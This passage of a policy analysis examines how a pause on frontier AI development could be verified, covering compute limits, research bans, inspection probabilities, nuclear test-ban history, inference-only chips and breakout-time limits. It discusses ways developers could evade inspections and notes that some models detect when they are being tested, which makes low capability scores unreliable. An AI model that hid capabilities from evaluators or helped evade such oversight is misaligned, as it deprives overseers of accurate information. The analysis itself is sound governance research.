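Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, though sometimes very few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and researchers can't find out which without a larger experiment. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the biggest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

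Efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a developer with 16 times its rival's compute still has 16 times as much effective compute after both adopt the method. The developer with more compute can also run more experiments, so it is likely to find the next method first. For these reasons, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can make up for their chip shortage through efficiency gains alone.

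This is reassuring for a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, but less reassuring for one that wants to keep a particular capability from existing anywhere, because a developer two years behind will still build it.

### Lower thresholds, total limits and capability tests

The simplest response is to lower the threshold on a schedule. Scher and colleagues would allow the limits in their draft to change after it took effect, and would require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Choosing the rate is difficult. If officials cut a limit of 10^26 FLOP threefold a year while efficiency improves tenfold a year, after two years the limit will be about 11 times the compute needed to match what 10^26 FLOP originally achieved. If they cut it too quickly, they will forbid a lot of harmless work. Eventually the limit would fall within reach of ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues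 doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

A limit on each developer's total compute would also cover the small experiments, practice problems and automated research that a limit on single runs misses. But it would have to be severe to have much effect. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, as IFP estimates, halving a developer's compute would set it back only about three months. Officials would also have to decide whether to count inference for customers toward the total. Exempting it would give developers a reason to mislabel research as customer inference.

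Capability tests measure what compute limits are meant to control. If a model trained within the limits is much more capable than its compute would predict, someone has probably found a better method, and officials have reason to investigate and perhaps lower the threshold. Scher considers these tests useful when inspectors can see little of a model's development, but testers need access to the model, so the tests can't reveal a secret one. Researchers also can't yet reliably predict capability from compute and data, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A low score is therefore less informative than a high one, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

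### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues add that a single discovery can bring years' worth of progress. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps developers evade verification, but would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

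A ban on this research would be much harder to police than a limit on large runs. Eight H100 chips cost about $250,000, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that size. Inspectors could watch the researchers instead, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans and software that scans a company's code for forbidden methods. He guesses that outlawing the research would by itself cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

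Publications raise a separate problem, though the United States has precedents for restricting them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of sensitive patent applications. But AI researchers routinely post papers and code online, and an important idea may take only a few lines to explain. Requiring approval before publication would resemble the encryption licensing system that Bernstein challenged. Officials would also have to predict which results might improve frontier models, and they could use the same powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

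One of Scher's measures avoids much of this by checking how developers use an idea instead of how it spreads. Inspectors would review the code for training runs in monitored data centers and reject any run that used unapproved new methods. A secret team could still make a discovery on a few chips, but it could not use the discovery in a large declared data center without exposing it to review.

However, the team could use it in a secret data center, and Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem. For now, a secret project also needs skilled people, who may talk or whose colleagues may notice that they have left their old jobs. Once a model can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of that model. Scher therefore suggests preventing the development of such models, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores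 on tests of AI research. Developers already sell models that write code, so a rule like this would come too late for those.

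## How likely must detection be for a pause to hold?

No inspection system would catch every forbidden training run, but a pause can hold despite some risk of undetected cheating. It holds as long as each developer or government expects to do worse by cheating than by complying.

### A simple inspection model

Suppose a developer gains G if it cheats undetected and loses P if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, its average result from cheating is (1 − p)G − pP. The developer loses on average by cheating when this is below zero, which happens when p is greater than G / (G + P).

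If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, inspectors need better than a 67% chance of catching the developer (10/15). If the penalty is 40, anything above 20% is enough (10/50). In theory, then, a government can make up for weak inspections with heavier penalties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar model to companies under data-protection law but puts more weight on detection than on the size of the fine. A company that regulators catch also suffers losses beyond the fine, and better detection makes both the fine and those losses more likely.

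Repeated checks raise the chance of detection, so a 10% chance each month becomes about 72% over a year (1 − 0.9^12). But the chance would reach only 29% by the end of the 100-day training run used as an example earlier. The formula also assumes that each month's chance of detection is independent of the others. If a site is too small for satellites to recognise, looking at it twelve times helps very little.

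A developer that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest point. Baker and colleagues estimate that a verification system detects violations about as well as its least effective part. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs at declared data centers but only 20% at secret ones, a developer able to use either can choose a secret one and face about a 20% chance of being caught.

### False accusations

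Inspectors may also flag innocent sites. If they check 200 sites and each innocent site has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm, they will wrongly suspect about four sites in every round, or about 48 a year with monthly rounds. Even if one site were cheating and the inspectors were certain to flag it, about four of the five alarms in that round would be false.

Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate to confirm each alarm would cut false alarms to about one a year. It would also let more real violations through, because if each check catches 90% of violations, both will catch only 81%.

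Punishing developers for false alarms weakens deterrence, because a developer that expects a penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If each honest site has a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm in a round, the chance that 200 such sites trigger none is under 2% (0.98^200). A government that treated any alarm as proof of cheating would probably abandon the pause after the first round, so inspectors need time to investigate before anyone makes an accusation.

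### If a lead in AI is decisive

The simple model assumes that a cheater can still be punished after being caught. But a government may believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI will be able to dominate everyone else. On that view, nobody could punish the winner, so P falls to zero and the formula requires detection to be certain. Even certain detection would be useless if it came after the cheater had built that AI.

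*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the model. Two countries pause, one of them six months behind the other. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other catches it and restarts the race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so the formula gives a detection threshold of 32%. The only penalty is losing the pause. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

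At that threshold, a government would gain nothing on average by cheating, but if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times the most that either country in the example would pay for. A government that thinks one successful breach could be disastrous will find the deterrence threshold much too low.

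The time available to respond also shrinks. At the start of Gan's pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the halted leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts a year later needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach would be quick enough at first but too slow a year later. In the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months.

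A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

Nobody knows whether a lead of a few months would be decisive. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that such a lead means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to put new AI to use. This argument is good for today's models but weaker for a model that could rapidly improve itself. In Gan's own example, the follower overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts on schedule, works faster, and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

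What governments believe may matter more than who is right. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, points out that a country that expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In 1958 they and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). The Soviet Union then ended it by announcing in a news broadcast that it had resumed testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviets evidently didn't mind the Americans finding out, and the immediate penalty, renewed American testing, wasn't enough to deter them.

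The treaty talks stalled over underground tests, because seismologists couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, wrote that the United States had reduced its demand from between 12 and 20 visits a year to between eight and ten. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven and the Soviets would not go above three.

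American officials disagreed about how many visits they needed. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unexplained tremors a year and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half. He would have accepted six visits, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Twelve days later, at a meeting with Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60. According to the notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), he said that six visits, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test.

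A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose 25 tremors a year remained unexplained and six of them were secret tests. Six is about the number of tests that one American laboratory thought it would need to develop a new type of bomb. If inspectors picked sites at random and could always recognise a test, seven visits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, and three visits would have about a 58% chance. If only one tremor was a secret test, seven visits would have a 28% chance of finding it, and three would have a 12% chance.

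Whether three visits were enough to deter the series depends on the penalty. At the 67% threshold from the first example, seven visits would deter it but three would not. At the 20% threshold, either number would be enough. Seismologists could estimate the chance of catching a test, but how much a secret series was worth to Moscow and how much doubt Washington should tolerate were political judgments.

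American negotiators had earlier resisted this conclusion. A paper from the Eisenhower years, in an archive hosted by the human-rights group ICAAD, rejects any quota based on "a purely political decision" and insists on scientific facts. Better seismology justified some of the later reductions. But according to the United Nations record of the Geneva talks, an American delegate explained that his government had offered a quota of seven "as a forward move to meet the Soviet position".

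In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could detect without inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) notes that testing continued underground for three more decades. The four-visit gap may not have been the real obstacle to a full ban, since Wiesner warned Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the Soviets might not want any test ban at that point.

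### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Khrushchev said he objected to inspections because they would help the Americans spy. According to Kimball and Boese, he compared American promises to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. Inspectors who look closely enough to find a violation will usually learn other things too.

The War on the Rocks essay draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue this is why arms control is so rare. An inspector checking that an AI training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centers do national-security work. Even short, regular reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with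 better AI.

This limits how much inspection a government will accept. If a pause is worth 10 to it and every 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 3 to it, it would agree to at most 33% detection. That would be enough with the large penalty in the first example, which requires 20%, but far too little with the small one, which requires 67%. Methods that reveal less, such as slow power meters and hashed network records, would raise the limit.

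Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggested that the United States accept Khrushchev's offer of three visits for the whole country and ask for three more that it could use only in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in these remote areas, which had few military secrets. He thought this arrangement would deter secret tests about as well as six visits anywhere.

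Negotiators could try something similar with data centers by giving inspectors more access to commercial sites than to military ones, but it would probably work less well. Kennedy had pointed out to Khrushchev that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would look highly suspicious, so a secret test there would have attracted attention. A forbidden training run in a military data center, however, might look like any other classified work.

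### Penalties at home and between states

A government that orders its own companies to pause can subpoena their records and question employees under oath, which makes cheating easier to detect. It can also ask a court to stop a training run. Fines make cheating more costly, and an order to stop using a forbidden model takes away some of the gain.

But the fines would have to be very large. If cheating would earn a company $10 billion and inspectors had a 20% chance of catching it, the fine and the company's other losses would together have to exceed $40 billion. Prosecuting the executives responsible might deter them better, since they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

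A rule that binds every company also removes a reason to continue development. Rodriguez notes that a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez expects this pressure to grow as AI does more of the research, because a company that paused for one month could then fall several months behind. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as an earlier failure of self-regulation. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

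A government that has these powers may not use them. Companies can challenge an order in court, and officials may hesitate to punish a company they rely on to stay ahead of China.

In a dispute between the United States and China, no court can order either government to open its records or pay a fine. A violation is punished only if the other government is willing to act, for example by imposing sanctions, cutting off chip sales or restarting its own development. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would deter a violation, and how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies. The War on the Rocks essay proposes that the two governments agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow.

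That would help, but each government would still have to believe the other's threat. In one case Gan considers, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. A milder response, such as stopping chip exports, might be more believable from the start because carrying it out would be less dangerous.

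### Would a US slowdown hand China the lead?

Many American politicians oppose a pause because they expect China to keep developing frontier AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Reuters. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted.

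People who think there is room for a slowdown give almost the same estimate of how far China trails the United States. In December 2026 Rodriguez put China six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk put it six to seven months behind. The ChinaTalk author suspects the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies delay releasing their best models.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and concluded that the difference had "effectively closed". But a small difference in scores can take months to make up. China also has unreleased models that outsiders can't test, so all these estimates could be off in either direction.

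The main disagreement is about how fast Chinese companies would catch up if American companies stopped. At their current pace, it would take six or seven months. ChinaTalk doubts that they could maintain that pace, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. They distill American models, copy methods that others have already proven, and buy training data once it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would gradually run out of things to copy.

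Gan's model describes China's position similarly, as a follower that starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. This is not independent evidence, because Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it. The result also depends on the follower getting 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in about six months.

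The United States would therefore be unlikely to lose its lead during a short pause. If every American developer had stopped for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, China, at its current pace, would have closed about a fifth of the gap. If the halt lasted more than a year, the United States would probably lose its lead unless China stopped too.

Slowing down would give up less of the American lead over China than stopping would. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI for research would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only delayed releases, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from the new models, so the gap might stay about the same. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China. This argument depends on American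 companies protecting their weights and research, since a theft during the slowdown could give China much of what it would otherwise have to develop itself.

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom analyst, saw the American talk of slowing down as a way to put pressure on China. "No company will actually slow down," he said in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, as quoted by Sputnik.

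## What would a credible moratorium consist of?

Governments that distrust each other would have to settle six questions before a pause began: what to forbid, what developers must declare, who inspects them, how to respond to a breach, how long the system takes to set up, and which uses of AI people would have to give up. Researchers and companies have published several designs since 2023. The designs differ widely on these questions, mainly because some are meant to stop development for decades and others to slow it by a few months.

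### Limits on training and research

The most detailed design is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on a council that could later admit others. The coalition would try to include nearly every country, since a pause by those two alone would last only until the next-closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

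The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need no permission. The upper limit is below the compute used to train two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP). People could keep using both, but nobody could legally train another model on that scale.

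Owners would have to declare their chips and keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the facilities at first, and might need fewer visits once engineers had developed tamper-resistant reporting features for the chips. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unapproved methods, because such methods would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

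Under these limits, a developer could break the draft's cap on post-training (further training of an existing model) using a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second, reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, after which the run needs approval. They reach the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in about six months. Officials could lower the limit on cluster size, but they would then have to monitor many more universities and small companies.

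The coalition would respond to a breach with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. If those failed, its members could act to disrupt the forbidden project, as countries have sometimes done to stop illegal weapons programs. Scher and colleagues don't promise that this would work. Leaders who feared that a secret project might succeed could still be tempted to abandon the agreement and build the forbidden AI themselves.

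The draft would take effect in stages, beginning with transparency between governments, because the political will for the full version doesn't exist yet. The pause could then last decades. The draft suggests that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough to work out how to align a superintelligence. One of its suggested conditions for ending the pause is that researchers should have been solving alignment problems successfully for years.

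People would keep today's models but lose any benefits better ones could have brought. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The draft would also give governments powers over chips and researchers that an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who think someone is likely to build a superintelligence and be able to control it.

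A treaty like this has to take effect before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, Barnett explains, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, either by looking for forbidden uses such as bioweapons development or by checking that chips ran only approved models.

### Stopping the production of training chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are practically useless for training new ones. Owners could keep their old chips, subject to inspection,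 until the new ones replaced them.

Much of the inspection would take place at chip factories. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), governments could watch for new factories, restrict the machines and materials they need, check which designs each factory makes, and use satellite images and electricity readings to confirm that closed factories stay closed. ASML's most advanced machines would be hard for a government to import unnoticed. Fithian, Holliday and an economist colleague write in *Mint* that each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

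Owners would also have to register the chips they already have. Fithian expects invoices and tax records to reveal most of them, since a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to reduce its taxes. This should work well for American companies, but a government buying chips for a secret program would have no such reason to report them.

He also thinks the size of a frontier training run helps inspectors. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and anyone cheating would have to disguise a similar effort. But investigators might fail to trace about a million existing chips, roughly ten times as many as that run used. Training also keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match Astra in the same time with about 400 chips after five years, and with two after ten.

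The three researchers acknowledge in Mint that the length of the pause depends partly on these gains. A shortage of training chips would slow the gains somewhat, but a ten-year pause would probably also need limits on research, like those in the draft treaty.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. A country that cheated would risk losing the agreement, and the researchers argue that this could hurt it more than cheating helped. Fithian thinks that if a superpower openly refused to join, others could slow it down a lot by withholding supplies, but stopping it would be much harder.

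Users would lose relatively little during a pause this long. Companies could expand their services with new inference-only chips, and scientists could still train models for declared, open research at internationally run sites. However, the researchers worry that without competition from new frontier models, the companies that already own one could exploit their customers unless regulators stopped them.

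### How an inference-only chip prevents training

A chip that can't change a model's weights can't train the model. *Hardwired* describes one such chip, the HC1, built by the Toronto startup Taalas. Taalas permanently etches the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into the silicon, so the chip can run the model but no program can overwrite those weights.

Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, though it has published no independent tests. An owner who wants a better model has to buy another chip, but this would matter less during a pause, since new frontier models would stop appearing. The HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, is also small. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

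Even the HC1's model can be changed somewhat, because the chip has ordinary memory that can hold an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters how the model behaves. A developer could train an adapter on other chips and load it onto the HC1. Etching the weights therefore prevents the owner from pre-training a new model on the chip, but not from running a modestly improved version of the old one.

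Other inference chips can load different models, which makes them more useful but harder to trust. Scher and Thiergart warn that owners could probably repurpose some existing ones for training without much effort, and cite a blog post about doing this with Amazon's Inferentia chip. Some designs may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a credible inference-only chip would take one to four years. Replacing the world's existing chips would presumably take longer.

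Inference-only chips could also generate the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, which would have covered about 80% of the work in the INTELLECT-2 run. A developer would then need only a few hidden training chips to update the weights. Chips that run only approved models would largely prevent this, because each update produces a new, unapproved model. But approved models on those chips could still write answers for a secret model to learn from, so inspectors would have to track the old training-capable chips.

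### Setting the limit by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that, if Iran abandoned the deal, it would still need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Arms-control experts call this period the breakout time.

A proposal from September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause in the same way. Under those limits, a skilled, well-funded team that broke the agreement would still need at least two to three years to build an AI that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. The target is long so that if officials aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year to detect the breach and respond.

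If compute is the only constraint, the breakout time is C / (n × s), where C is the compute needed to train the dangerous model, n is the number of chips and s is the number of operations each chip performs per second. If C is 10^28 FLOP and a country has five million chips that each sustain 4×10^14 FLOP per second, it could break out in about 58 days. To keep its breakout time at two years, the agreement would have to limit the country to about 400,000 chips. If training then became three times as efficient, the limit would have to fall to about 130,000.

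Nobody knows the real value of C, which is a serious weakness. Nuclear experts can estimate a breakout time from centrifuges and uranium stocks, but a similar estimate for AI would require forecasting the results of research. The models that a pause permits would also speed up that research. A model close to the forbidden level can help its developer reach that level, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the centrifuges run faster.

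A breakout time of two to three years might also require companies to give up models they already have. The proposal's author thought in September that developers were one to two years from AI that could fully improve itself, and suggested destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models. But hidden copies could survive, and the best downloadable models were only six to eight months behind.

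Officials could adjust the limits during the pause. If someone published a more efficient training method, officials could reduce the number of chips each country may hold or withdraw the most capable permitted models. But each change would require rival governments to agree on a new forecast.

Breakout time also shrinks if countries keep adding chips. Gan raises this problem with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Ending the production of training-capable chips would prevent most of this growth. Destroying existing chips and their supply chain would lengthen breakout time far more, perhaps to a decade or longer, according to Scher and colleagues. They decided against recommending this so that people could keep using existing models.

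### From failed tests to a legal waiting period

*Coordinated Pausing* proposed in 2023 that if one developer's model failed a safety test, every frontier developer would halt certain research until they had analysed the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place. Users would lose little, because nothing would stop until a test failed. But a company that reported a failure would have to halt its own work, which would give it a reason not to test very hard. The plan also needs competitors to cooperate. When OpenAI halted some training after the Hugging Face attack in 2026, no rule required anyone else to stop.

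The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would give the government a similar power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could stop a company from training or deploying a model beyond a threshold if the company had not improved its safety measures to match. Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds. Frontier companies would have to report serious incidents, and to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using one internally. Embedded evaluators, government agencies and licensed testers would check their work.

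Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. The agency could lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that concerns him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

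The AI Futures Project's model predicts a smaller effect. Lifland reports that if the 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates and are very uncertain. The delay is probably shorter than the sum of the waits because developers would keep working with older models in the meantime. In the same model, postponing one pre-training run for six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

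A waiting period could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, a waiting period lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Amodei would combine the waiting period with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centers, which might offset the problem by slowing the follower down.

The power to block training is of little use if the government must meet too high a standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

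Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a narrower bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to stop a model, and that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An unfinished model would rarely meet that standard, because most of the harm would come after training. Amodei's November outline refers instead to an "unacceptable risk" and explicitly covers training. That wording gives regulators more freedom but is also easier to dispute. Lifland also expects disputed decisions, but would still rather give the power to the government than trust the companies.

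The table compares the five designs.

| Design | What it forbids | What parties declare | Who inspects | Response to a breach | Set-up | Lost uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP and research toward superintelligence | Chips and medium-sized runs | Coalition officials, with help from intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | In stages | Better general-purpose models, perhaps for decades |
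| Hardwired pause | Making training-capable chips and training frontier models | Existing chips and factory output | Each country verifies the other | Possible collapse of the agreement | One to four years for the new chips | New frontier models, for about ten years |
| Breakout-time limit | Models and chip stocks that allow a breakout within two to three years | Chips and models | An authority overseeing the pause | Tighter limits, possibly force | Long, since it needs a full chip inventory | New models and perhaps some existing ones |
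| *Coordinated Pausing* | Certain research after a failed test | Dangerous test results | Developers test their own models | Pressure from other developers and the public | Short, once good tests exist | Few until a test fails |
| Amodei's outline | Early use of new models in research, and training that is too risky | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | Government blocks the model | Needs a new law | Short delays to new models |

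### Is a full stop easier to verify?

*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that a complete stop would be easier to enforce than regulated development, which people often propose because they think a stop is too hard to enforce. The essay sets political obstacles aside. By "stopping" it means a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips, which goes far beyond a halt in training.

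If a moratorium lets some development continue, inspectors have to find the chips and also judge whether each job running on them is legal. Governments have to agree on what is safe, even though tests of AI are immature and each side could build models designed to pass the other's tests. A country that leaves the agreement would already have the chips to train a more powerful model in months or adapt an existing one in days. If it first had to rebuild its chip factories, it would need years, which would give others time to negotiate.

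A moratorium would be easier to verify if it required data centers to be empty. Inspectors could then detect a breach by walking in, whereas at a working data center they need power meters, re-runs and trusted computers to find a small forbidden run.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a temporary pause as the simplest option for the United States. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers. If companies could instead use 25% of their compute for safety research and 5% for improving capabilities, auditors would have to tell the two apart. The group would avoid most of this problem by requiring companies to publish their safety work, because any capability research hidden in it would then also help their competitors.

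A company could get around even the simple rule by having an outside customer generate training data and send it back, or by generating a stock of data before the pause for later use.

The essay's argument is weaker for a pause that leaves the chips running, because inspectors would still have to tell training from inference and a country could still break out of the pause quickly. Most of the advantage comes from dismantling the hardware, which would end nearly everything people now do with large AI models.

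Dismantling would also make hidden chips more valuable. If two rival countries each have five million declared chips, a secret stock of 29,000 adds about 0.6% to one side's total. If both have destroyed their declared chips, the same stock could make its owner the only country able to train a large model. The first inventory would therefore have to be even more accurate. A commenter on the essay raises a related objection, that a pause leaves development to rogue actors and secret projects, while safety testing keeps it in companies that outsiders can watch.

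The essay is probably right that inspectors could verify a complete stop more easily once they had found the chips. But governments would have to give up much more, so a complete stop could still be harder to achieve.

A legal ban alone doesn't bring these advantages. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar repeated the call after Amodei published his outline, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). WLRN quotes part of their definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Inspectors would need a limit on compute or chips to stop a run in time, as they would with the 2023 letter's GPT-4 standard.

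### The case against a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine, science and reducing poverty. He believes developers can build it safely, since the size of the risk depends on their choices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

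His worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries can verify. Either kind of pause would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Many would only be postponed, but ten years could be too long for someone with a disease that AI might have helped to cure. His belief that developers can build AI safely is the hardest to test, and his promise to stop if the evidence changes leaves Anthropic to decide when it has.

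Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks are needed, he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause American research first, to gain time and show that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate something like Plan A or the MIRI draft. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Holliday also told Nautilus that a temporary American pause might make China more interested in joining a pause.

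This plan could fail if negotiations outlasted the American lead. The talks during the nuclear test moratorium lasted much longer than that without producing a treaty. But the United States could set a date for resuming development, so a failed attempt need not use up the whole lead. Whether the attempt is worth a few months depends mainly on how dangerous development would be without a pause, which is what Amodei and Lifland disagree about most.

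### Which measures would expose which evasions?

A strict pause would probably combine several of these designs. It could limit compute by model lineage, register chips, stop production of new training chips, place evaluators inside companies and reward whistleblowers. In the table, "partial" means a measure would probably expose a large or careless violation but could miss a careful one.

| Evasion route | Measure most likely to expose it | How well it works |
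|---|---|---|
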